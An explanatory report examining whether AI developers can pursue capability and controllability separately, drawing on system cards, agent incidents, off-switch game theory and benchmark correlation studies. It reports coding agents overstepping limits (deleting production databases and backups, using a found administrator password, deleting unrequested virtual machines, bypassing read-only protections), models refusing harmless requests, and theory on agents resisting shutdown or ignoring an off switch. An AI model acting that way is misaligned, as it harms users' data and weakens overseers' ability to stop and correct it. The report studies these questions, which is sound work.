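# Whether AI Developers Can Pursue Capability and Controllability as Separate Goals

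## What capability, controllability and separability mean

Companies that develop large language models, the programs behind chatbots and a growing range of automated office and programming work, want their models to do more and also to follow instructions, keep within limits and accept correction. Whether these are two goals or one goal described in two ways depends a good deal on what "capability" and "controllability" mean, and researchers do not all use these terms the same way.

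Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent, "Fix the bug that stops customers logging in, but do not touch the database." A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands.

*Capability* is what a model can do when it tries. Here, it is whether the agent can trace the fault and repair it, and developers usually measure it as the share of such tasks a model completes. *Instruction following* is doing what a user or developer asked, within any limits they stated, so a repair that alters the database fails even if every customer can log in again. *Controllability* is broader and means how reliably people can direct, limit, correct and stop a model. It includes a programmer's ability to halt the agent on seeing it go wrong and an administrator's decision to withhold the database password. *Alignment* is the match between what a model tries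 to do and what its developer or user intends.

In *Position*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) define controllability as an operator's ability to interrupt, override, redirect and constrain a running agent. They add that the agent must stay useful when nobody is giving such orders, which rules out an agent that does nothing. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes much the same ability as something the human has, and notes that operators must also understand the situation well enough to use it. For example, an operator who cannot tell that the agent has opened a database may not know to stop it.

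Li and colleagues distinguish controllability from alignment. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) specify in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary. An agent that tries to rewrite the customer records against its developer's wishes remains under control if the database is locked and the lock holds. Li and colleagues hold that aligned behaviour does not guarantee that anyone can stop an agent. The two claims are compatible because Li and colleagues are writing about models that behave well on average, the only kind anyone has built, while Uuk and colleagues have a perfectly aligned system in mind.

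Uuk and colleagues borrow four kinds of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which differ in how literally an agent takes an order. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to leave the database alone. Under explicit control, the agent follows the exact words, so it doesn't touch the database but might edit a script that wipes the database at the next restart. Under implicit control, it applies common sense and leaves the script alone too. Under intention-based control, it works out why the programmer gave the order (the database presumably holds live customer data) and tests its repair on a copy. Under delegated control, it acts on its own view of what the programmer would approve, and may decide that the database needs repairing after all. Yampolskiy argues that more latitude prevents the accidents that come from literal obedience, but also makes the agent harder to predict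 and therefore harder to control.

### Three ways to get the request wrong

The agent may lack the skill to fix the login code. It searches the code, changes the wrong function and returns a program that still locks customers out, but it leaves the database intact.

The model might also repair the login code but add a column to the customer table in the process, which the second half of the instruction ruled out. This is a *missed constraint*, where the model does the task but ignores a stated condition. Many missed constraints are trivial, such as a 230-word summary when the user asked for 200.

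In *overreach*, the model pursues the user's task past its stated or plainly intended limits. The agent finds the database locked, finds an administrator's password in a nearby file, and uses it to rewrite the customer records because that would get the login page working. A model can overreach without breaking a stated condition, since few programmers would think to forbid this in advance. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, call it overeagerness and distinguish it from scheming, in which a model works towards a goal that diverges from the user's. The line between overreach and a missed constraint is not always sharp, and a log of commands may not be enough to tell which of them led to the change in the database.

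Cases similar to the example have occurred. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live company database during a declared code freeze, wiping records on more than 1,200 executives. In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reported that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

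In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model able to repair complex software fails to leave something alone, the problem is one of authorization, not capability. They formally define an action as overeager if the request does not authorize it, openly or by implication, and it either changes something (a file, a running process) or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as stored passwords. The definition does not depend on whether the task succeeded. In their standard example, a user asks for a tidy-up of a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and the only backup of a set of live passwords. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five files, and the automatic check for task success still passed because the junk was gone.

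Some of this may be lack of capability after all, because working out what a user would permit is itself a skill. When Qu and colleagues made the agent guess, by removing a paragraph stating what the user consented to from 76 otherwise identical scenarios, the rate of overreach by Claude Code running the Sonnet 4.6 model rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. The effect is probably smaller in general, since with another model it shrank from 17 percentage points to under 3 in a larger set of scenarios that varied in several other ways at once. But having to guess cannot explain all of the overreach. Lim and Neo gave three recent models the task of editing a read-only file, then repeated the test with a written rule against getting round such protections. With the rule in place, two of the models stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, continued.

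Skill can make overreach more likely, because an agent that cannot get around a locked file has to stop there. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that family of models, attributes such behaviour in coding work to overeagerness to finish and a tendency to treat any action as allowed unless someone has unambiguously prohibited it. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence is part of the cause, but models also need persistence to complete long, difficult tasks. In one incident inside the company, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the family, to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model was able to delete virtual machines, but when it could not find those names where it looked, it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code.

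### How developers make and document a model

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. The model gains most of its knowledge in this stage, but at this point it continues text and does not reliably carry out requests. Fine-tuning then trains it on examples of requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader (a person, another model or an automatic test) scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. OpenAI's InstructGPT models of 2022 are the classic example of the full sequence. OpenAI says that its current models learn to reason before answering through reinforcement learning, and that this reasoning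 also helps them follow the company's guidelines. The same process therefore contributes to both capability and instruction following, but it can also bring them into conflict. If the grader for a bug-fixing task checks only whether customers can log in, it rewards a repair that went through the database as highly as one that did not.

A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests of capability and safety. OpenAI calls its card for GPT-5.6 a "detailed report of the work we did to understand and mitigate" the models' risks before deployment, and Anthropic describes its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 as a set of pre-release evaluations, grouped by area. Much of what the public knows about the controllability of the strongest models comes from such cards. They contain results that no outsider could obtain, such as the incident with the virtual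 machines, but the company that sells the model also chooses and runs most of the tests. Developers can also change a card after publication. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Three senses of "separable"

Two properties are separable *in definition* if one can describe either without mentioning the other. Capability and controllability meet this test fairly easily. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separates the question of whether AI systems will develop the abilities needed to undermine human control from the question of whether they would use them that way. Alignment is harder to separate from capability. If it meant doing what the developer wants, a chess program that won more games would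 be better aligned, since its developer wants it to win. The word "tries" in the definition above keeps the two separate, because a weak program that tries to win is as well aligned, in that respect, as a strong one.

Capability and controllability are separable *in measurement* if their scores can change independently. Defining them differently does not guarantee this, because a test may measure both. An agent too weak to open a database cannot damage it, so it will look obedient. An agent that loses track of one condition in a list of ten will look disobedient, though the cause may be a lack of skill.

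When researchers score capability and controllability separately, one model sometimes does better than another on the first and worse on the second. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scored coding agents both on whether they met a task's objective and on what else they did along the way. On chores such as moving and deleting files, with the same agent software around each model, OpenAI's GPT-5 missed the objective less often than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (26.5% of the time against 40.5%), but more often deleted files that nobody had asked it to delete (24% against 8%). GPT-5 also made fewer needless changes to the computer's settings and installed software (1% against 8.5%), so a single controllability score would have hidden that each model behaved better in one respect and worse in another.

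OpenAI's own test of destructive actions has the same problem. It places a user's unsaved work in the agent's way and reports how often the agent leaves that work alone, and how often it does so while also completing the task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and 0.44, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 and 0.44. The combined score alone does not show that the newer model overwrote users' work somewhat more often, because it also completed a larger share of the tasks in which it left that work alone.

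Finally, capability and controllability are separable *in development* if a developer can train one without changing the other. Finding that the two do not rise and fall together across finished models does not prove this. In a test where agents ran into a barrier such as an access-denied message, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and the more capable GPT-6 Astra in 19%, so greater capability does not have to bring more overreach. But OpenAI changed many things between the two models, and says its alignment work on Astra ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The comparison cannot show whether the gain in capability increased overreach and the alignment work reduced it by more, or whether the two never interacted. Finding out would require changing one part of a single model's training and measuring both properties before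 and after.

Developers can also change controllability without training. Qu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6, with the same weights, inside several agent products. They found overreach in 1.1% of runs with OpenHands, which pauses to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% with Claude Code in a more permissive mode. The OpenHands figure leaves out runs that timed out, which may make it look slightly better than it is. The caution did not greatly reduce the amount of work finished. Averaged over the models that both products ran, OpenHands completed about 75% of tasks and Claude Code about 70%. This is good evidence that a company can make an *agent* easier to control without making it less capable. Whether the same is true of the *model* remains open, and that matters more as people give agents longer tasks and become less willing to answer questions along the way.

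Whether capability and controllability are separable in these senses is the first of three questions about companies that build such systems. The second is how much a model's failure to follow instructions should weaken confidence in its developer's safety claims. For example, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model behaved in a more aligned way than other developers' models but still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. The third is how developers that say they put safety first justify selling ever stronger models while their own system cards record such behaviour.

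## Theoretical arguments for and against treating them as separate

### Intelligence and goals

The best-known argument for separating what a system can do from what it tries to do is the *orthogonality thesis*. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He pictures intelligence and goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. For example, an agent could plan far better than any person and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

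Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to capability as developers measure it. He takes no view on whether a goal such as counting sand is irrational. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may well be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

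Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that this sense of intelligence is too narrow, because a machine with general intelligence would also reflect on its goals and might drop a pointless one. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine only needs to be good at achieving its goals to be dangerous, even if its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

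*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a different objection, that intelligence never arises without values. What an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive, so its knowledge reflects what matters to it. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* adds that some of an agent's values are bound up with its language, its architecture and its picture of itself, and shift as its thinking improves. These points have some force for language models, which learn facts and habits of conduct from the same text. But they concern which agents are likely to exist, while Bostrom's thesis is about which are possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of that thesis by arguing that superintelligent agents with more or less arbitrary goals could physically exist. And the values that come with intelligence need not be ones that people would want.

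The thesis is therefore hard to refute, but it gives developers little guidance. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who warn about AI tend to move from "an unfriendly AI is possible" to "an unfriendly AI is likely" without the separate argument that the second claim needs. Bostrom himself notes that the thesis does not imply that someone who knows how to build a superintelligent agent would find it easy in practice to give it a chosen goal.

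Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with a second claim, *instrumental convergence*, which suggests that capability and controllability are linked. An agent is more likely to reach its goal if nobody switches it off or changes the goal, so agents with very different goals would have similar reasons to resist both. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice those reasons. If both claims are right, a highly capable system can have any goal, but a system whose goals are slightly wrong becomes harder to stop as it becomes more capable. The orthogonality thesis therefore supports separating capability from alignment, but it doesn't support the idea that capability and controllability vary independently.

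### Whether skill is part of alignment

In *What is the alignment problem?*, Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, calls a system capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. Any failure is then a capability problem, an alignment problem or both. Telling them apart can be very hard, because showing that a system is misaligned means showing that it could have done something it didn't do. Leike compares this to a caller who can't tell whether a customer service representative doesn't know the answer to a question or has orders not to give it.

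A definition that relies on the word "intended" has the same problem as the chess example, in which the program seems better aligned the more games it wins. Faster chips would also count as a gain in alignment, because they let a developer train a larger model whose answers are closer to what users wanted. Capability is part of alignment under this definition, so the two cannot be separate goals.

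The usual reply is that alignment concerns only what a system *tries* to do. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, gives the example of an assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because they were trying to get what the employer wanted. Learning about the preference for oranges would make them a better assistant but no more aligned. This answers the objection, but Christiano concedes that nobody knows exactly what "trying" means for an AI system, and that one cannot simply infer a system's motives from the objective it was optimized for. Evolution, for example, optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but few people aim at that. The definition also stops making sense for systems too weak to recognize the person they are supposed to serve.

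The objection is weaker against controllability, because whether an agent stops when told to is a different matter from how well it does its work. The agent still needs some skill to apply an order sensibly.

A second version of the objection is that even if capability and alignment are different properties, the techniques that improve one may improve the other. One example is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated to judge directly. Two AI agents argue for different answers, and a person decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. In their first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels, which the debaters revealed in turn. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from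 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

The judge improved here, which looks like an alignment method raising capability. But the debaters could see the whole image from the start, so the combined system gained access to information that part of it already had. The gain was also less reliable on harder questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which debate did not make judges more accurate and a 2023 experiment on the same set of questions in which it did. Other researchers found that a debater defending a false answer can build an argument so long and tangled that an honest opponent has no short rebuttal.

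Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers supply the score, is a stronger example. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) notes that it made language models both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently. Programs that look for mistakes in a model's answers also serve both goals, since they catch misbehaviour and help to produce better training data. Ngo concludes that "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems well but research badly. He would instead ask whether research focuses on average performance or on rare worst cases. He compares this to computer security, which in principle is just good software engineering but in practice rarely happens unless it is some team's main priority. By this standard, training that helps an agent fix more login pages, but doesn't change its one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting a database,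 belongs near the capabilities end of the spectrum.

Some researchers respond by counting a method as alignment only if it will still work on systems much more capable than people. Human feedback may fail this test, because it depends on people telling good answers from bad ones. Leike calls aligning systems on tasks that people find hard to evaluate "the hard problem of alignment", and points out that a system might fool its evaluators in ways they could not easily detect. Under this stricter definition, the fact that human feedback made chatbots more useful is not evidence that developers are solving the alignment problem along the way.

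The stricter definition restores a clear difference between the two goals, but it makes progress on alignment very hard to demonstrate, since a method's success on one model doesn't prove that it will work on a much stronger one. It also leaves out most of what a company's customers would call controllability, such as whether a current agent respects a code freeze.

### The off-switch game

The arguments so far have mostly been about definitions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical answer to the narrower question of when a machine whose goal is to help a person would let that person switch it off.

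In their model, a robot must decide whether to take an action whose value to a person is U. The robot's objective is to maximize U, but it is uncertain what U is. It can act without consulting the person, which is worth E[U], the average of U weighted by the probabilities the robot assigns to its possible values. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person's decision. A person who never errs allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Waiting is therefore worth at least as much as either alternative, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. It is strictly better than both if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

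Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, since the person blocks the action when it is bad. If the robot learns more about the person and its probability that the action is good rises to 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9, so the advantage of deferring shrinks from 4 to 0.1. If the person also gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, the value of deferring falls to 9.4 and the robot does better by acting.

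| Probability that the action is good | Person's error rate | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 2 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 5% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 0% | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

In general, if the robot gives the action a probability p of being good, with p above one half, and the person errs at a rate e, then acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e). Deferring is better exactly when e is smaller than 1 − p, that is, when the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

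Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a similar result for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C), where π′ is how steeply the person's chance of approving rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and the person has good judgement, and less when it expects U to be strongly positive or strongly negative. A robot certain of what the person wants should defer only to someone who never errs. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

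The robot's uncertainty still matters in later versions of the game that make other assumptions about human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person sends the robot a message about their preferences. The paper proves that when the person is imperfect, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

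The robot in this model is aligned by construction, since its only goal is to do well by the person. Its willingness to be switched off is a by-product of that goal and its uncertainty about what the person wants. Without that uncertainty, the robot would no longer be controllable, even though its goal would be the same. Knowing what people want is a useful capability, so in this model an improvement in capability can reduce controllability even when alignment is perfect.

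In the last row of the table, the person is better off on average if the robot ignores the switch, so ignoring it is not obviously bad. It is dangerous when the robot is confident and mistaken. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that the game was supposed to help because nobody can write down human preferences correctly. If the person might send a misleading signal, whether the robot defers depends on its *prior*, the beliefs it starts with, and a correct prior is presumably just as hard to write down.

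In Neth's example, a small chance of human error is enough to make an assistant act without asking. An assistant called Rob thinks that booking an expensive hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to his user Alice, with every value in that range equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, Rob does better by booking without asking, even though he sees a 10% chance that she would dislike the hotel. The threshold is this low because a bad booking loses only 5 on average, while wrongly cancelling a good one loses 45. Rob might still listen to Alice, but at an error rate of 2% he would book whatever she said.

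The result also depends on what each party knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth +5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. The assistant therefore does better by sometimes bypassing her, even though she always makes the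 best choice given what she knows.

Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that knows everything the person knows never needs to ask. Between the extremes, giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can sometimes make the assistant ask less. A gain in a machine's knowledge therefore does not always weaken its reason to defer. One remedy is for the assistant to report everything it has observed. It can then always leave the decision to the person without loss, though full reporting may be hard when it has observed a lot, such as the contents of ten thousand files.

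Several other assumptions matter. The robot must share the person's goal, choose whatever has the highest expected value and revise its beliefs correctly, although Neth notes that correct revision is computationally intractable in general. Asking must not reduce the value of the outcome. At probability 0.99, subtracting 0.2 for the person's time would be enough to make acting without asking the better choice, even if the person never erred. The person's answer must also be the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide. Critics call a more general form of this worry "fully updated deference". A robot that expects to work out people's preferences by watching them can foresee a time when it will have no further reason to defer, and may resist being switched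 off before then.

A developer might try to avoid these problems by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Correcting a robot's overconfidence can therefore serve both goals, making it more useful and easier to switch off. The goals conflict once the robot is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because further doubt makes it more willing to defer but less useful. This loss of usefulness is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

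Other theorists have looked for controllability that does not depend on doubt. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown button being pressed, even to their own detriment. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes his proposed remedy, an agent that has no preference between a longer and a shorter run and so would not need to be uncertain about its objective. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate objectives and ranks deference to people above the reward for the task. In the last row of the table, a robot that always put deference first would accept 9.4 instead of 9.8, but its designer would no longer have to trust the robot's estimate of 0.99.

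### Hard limits as a goal of their own

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, make a similar case for language models without the mathematics. They use "capability control" to mean setting firm limits on what a model may do, so that nobody can get certain behavior from it, whether by asking or by attacking it. In this report's terms, capability control is the power to limit, which is one part of controllability.

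They argue that alignment can't do this job because it depends on context. A model that follows people's intentions and values has to accept some requests in a classroom that it would refuse elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Under a hard limit, detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal would be off limits to everyone, whatever reason they gave, so faking the context wouldn't help attackers.

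One could object that a perfectly aligned model would recognise the pretence and need no separate limits. Siddiqui and colleagues answer that nobody should rely on alignment being perfect, and that limits are a backstop for when it fails. They also worry that a company that sees limits as a by-product of alignment will tend to look for them only in training, and neglect the data a model learns from and the safeguards around it after release.

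This is a good argument for having two *goals*, but it does not show that a developer can pursue one without affecting the other, and Siddiqui and colleagues don't claim that it does. They accept that the virology needed to develop vaccines also helps someone who wants to make a pathogen, so removing the dangerous knowledge also removes some of the model's legitimate ability. Critics say that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove cleanly. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that making it harder to extract is still worthwhile, because most attackers have limited resources. An absolute rule will also sometimes be wrong, for instance when the request really does come from a vaccine laboratory. Such a rule also shifts control away from users, who cannot lift it. Uuk and colleagues note more generally that a system aligned with its developer may leave its users with less control.

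The *alignment tax* is the capability a model loses when its developer trains it to behave as intended. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that most of this loss comes from imposing limits, and little from teaching the model to follow people's intentions. As evidence they cite models that refuse harmless requests, which they blame on safety guardrails. This evidence is weak, because a model that refuses a harmless request has also misread what its user wanted, which could equally be called a failure of alignment. They concede that developers impose limits and teach models to follow intentions at the same time, which makes the source of the loss hard to isolate. But if the conjecture is right, instruction following and usefulness should mostly rise together, and only the limits should reduce capability.

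### What theory leaves open

The theoretical arguments establish that capability and controllability are distinct concepts. One can describe, without contradiction, a brilliant planner with a worthless goal or a devoted assistant that nobody can switch off. The arguments also identify conditions under which capability and controllability would conflict, but they cannot establish how often real models meet those conditions.

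Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents follow rules such as maximizing expected value, but acknowledges that nothing in the design of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. A model might stop when told simply because its training rewarded stopping, without calculating anything, or it might carry on for equally simple reasons. If orthogonality holds, researchers also can't infer from a system's ability to escape control whether it would use that ability, so they have to observe how each model behaves.

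The game's central prediction is that an agent that reasons like the robot will become more cautious as it becomes less sure of what its user wants. One of the few results that bear on this prediction does not fit it well. When Qu and colleagues removed the paragraph stating what the user had consented to, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 had less information about its user's wishes, yet it overstepped four times as often. However, they did not design the experiment to test the game, and the paragraph may have worked as a prohibition as well as a source of information.

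## Comparisons across many models

Researchers can study how often capability and controllability conflict in real models by scoring many models on both and checking whether the same ones do well on each. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They suspected that many safety benchmarks really measure capability, which would let a company present a more capable model as a safer one, a practice they call "safetywashing."

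### How the Safetywashing study worked

Ren and colleagues began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores didn't count for more. They then found the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, and used it to give each model a single capability score. This score accounts for about 70% of the variation in the benchmark results, so a model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the others. The capability scores ranged from −7.56 for the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

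The last step was to compare the capability score with each safety benchmark using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5 on safety. Two models' ranks differ by 1 and the rest match, so the squared differences, d², add up to 2. For n models the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

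Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages, so they would write a correlation of 0.9 as 90%. They treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. The table gives some of their results for chat models, and every benchmark in it is scored so that higher means safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
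|---|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers in conversation, graded by a language model | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers in conversation, by public vote | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Following instructions a program can check | IFEval | 57.8% |
| Keeping to a rule when the user tries to get round it | RuLES Red Team | 16.1% |
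| Resisting prompts written to defeat safety training | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the main alignment benchmarks in the study, produced results much like those of ordinary capability tests. MT-Bench scores also had a 79.8% correlation with training computation. Bias benchmarks mostly had low correlations. The result for weapons knowledge is close to automatic, because that benchmark tests what a model knows and counts the knowledge as unsafe. The result for sycophancy is more surprising, since nothing in the scoring requires more capable models to agree with users more often.

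The paper's appendix reports the results most closely related to controllability. IFEval tests whether a model meets constraints such as a word count or a required keyword. RuLES gives a model rules to keep in 14 scenarios, and its correlation with capability was 41.6% when the test was straightforward, 23.5% when the user sent unrelated messages and 16.1% when the user disguised a request to break the rule. More capable models were therefore better at following simple instructions, but hardly better at keeping a rule when a user tried to make them break it. Among base models, which have had only pretraining, the correlation between IFEval and capability was 16.6%. Capability may help a model follow instructions mainly after a developer has trained it to do so.

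The scoring formula can also determine whether a property looks separable from capability. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues measured calibration with two standard formulas. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score also includes a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a more accurate model scores better even if it is no better calibrated.

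Ren and colleagues estimated that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. They concluded that AI safety research should pursue only goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". They argued that companies will build larger models anyway, so problems that shrink with scale need no special effort, and safety researchers should work on the ones that remain. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a blog post about the study, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) wrote that properties that improve with scale "can be left to capabilities researchers".

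### Objections to the method

A correlation across models does not show that capability causes the safety property. A reader of the post, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and that developers may have put more safety work into newer models, which could produce the correlation alone. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their strongest models, the strongly negative correlation between capability and scores on the weapons knowledge benchmark could turn positive. adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point for working out which problems will persist.

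Rank correlation also ignores how much the scores change. In the five-model example, the safety scores could be 30, 20, 50, 70 and 90, or they could be 90.1, 90.0, 90.2, 90.3 and 90.4. The correlation is 0.9 either way. In the second case, though, a large gain in capability barely raises the safety score, and no company could advertise such a small improvement as a breakthrough. Another reader, nostalgebraist, suggested that the slope might be a better measure, because a benchmark is useful for safetywashing only if its score rises a lot with capability. adamk replied that the authors had not thought closely about the choice and had used correlations as a standard measure across benchmarks.

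The proposal to leave scale-dependent properties to capability researchers is harder to defend. A property that improves with every new model can still matter a great deal, because people give better models more to do. If a new coding agent oversteps its instructions half as often per task but handles ten times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises fivefold.

According to adamk and colleagues, the ideal would be training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. If someone found such a technique for obedience and every developer adopted it, obedience would correlate strongly with capability. Oddly, further work on obedience would then no longer count as safety research under the definition. Ren and colleagues accept something like this, since they expect the list of safety problems to change over time. Their test is a sensible guide to which research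 to fund next, but it can't establish whether a property matters for safety.

Finally, people's preferences in a chat are a poor measure of controllability. Voters in Chatbot Arena pick the answer they like better, which rewards knowledge and clear writing, but their votes cannot show whether an agent would stop when told to. On MT-Bench, some of the best base models beat many chat models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, treats the Arena rating as a measure of *capability* and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between that rating and safety. The high correlations for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are therefore only weak evidence that control comes with capability, though they are good evidence that the benchmarks are mislabelled.

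### Repeating the analysis on newer models

The largest follow-up so far broadly supports Ren and colleagues. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that scores on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to scores on other benchmarks with the same label. Their findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

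One example is BBQ, a bias test whose accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The right answer is that it's impossible to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

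Refusal tests were an exception to the link with capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and the two kinds of test needed separate scores. This fits Siddiqui and colleagues' conjecture that firm limits make a model less useful.

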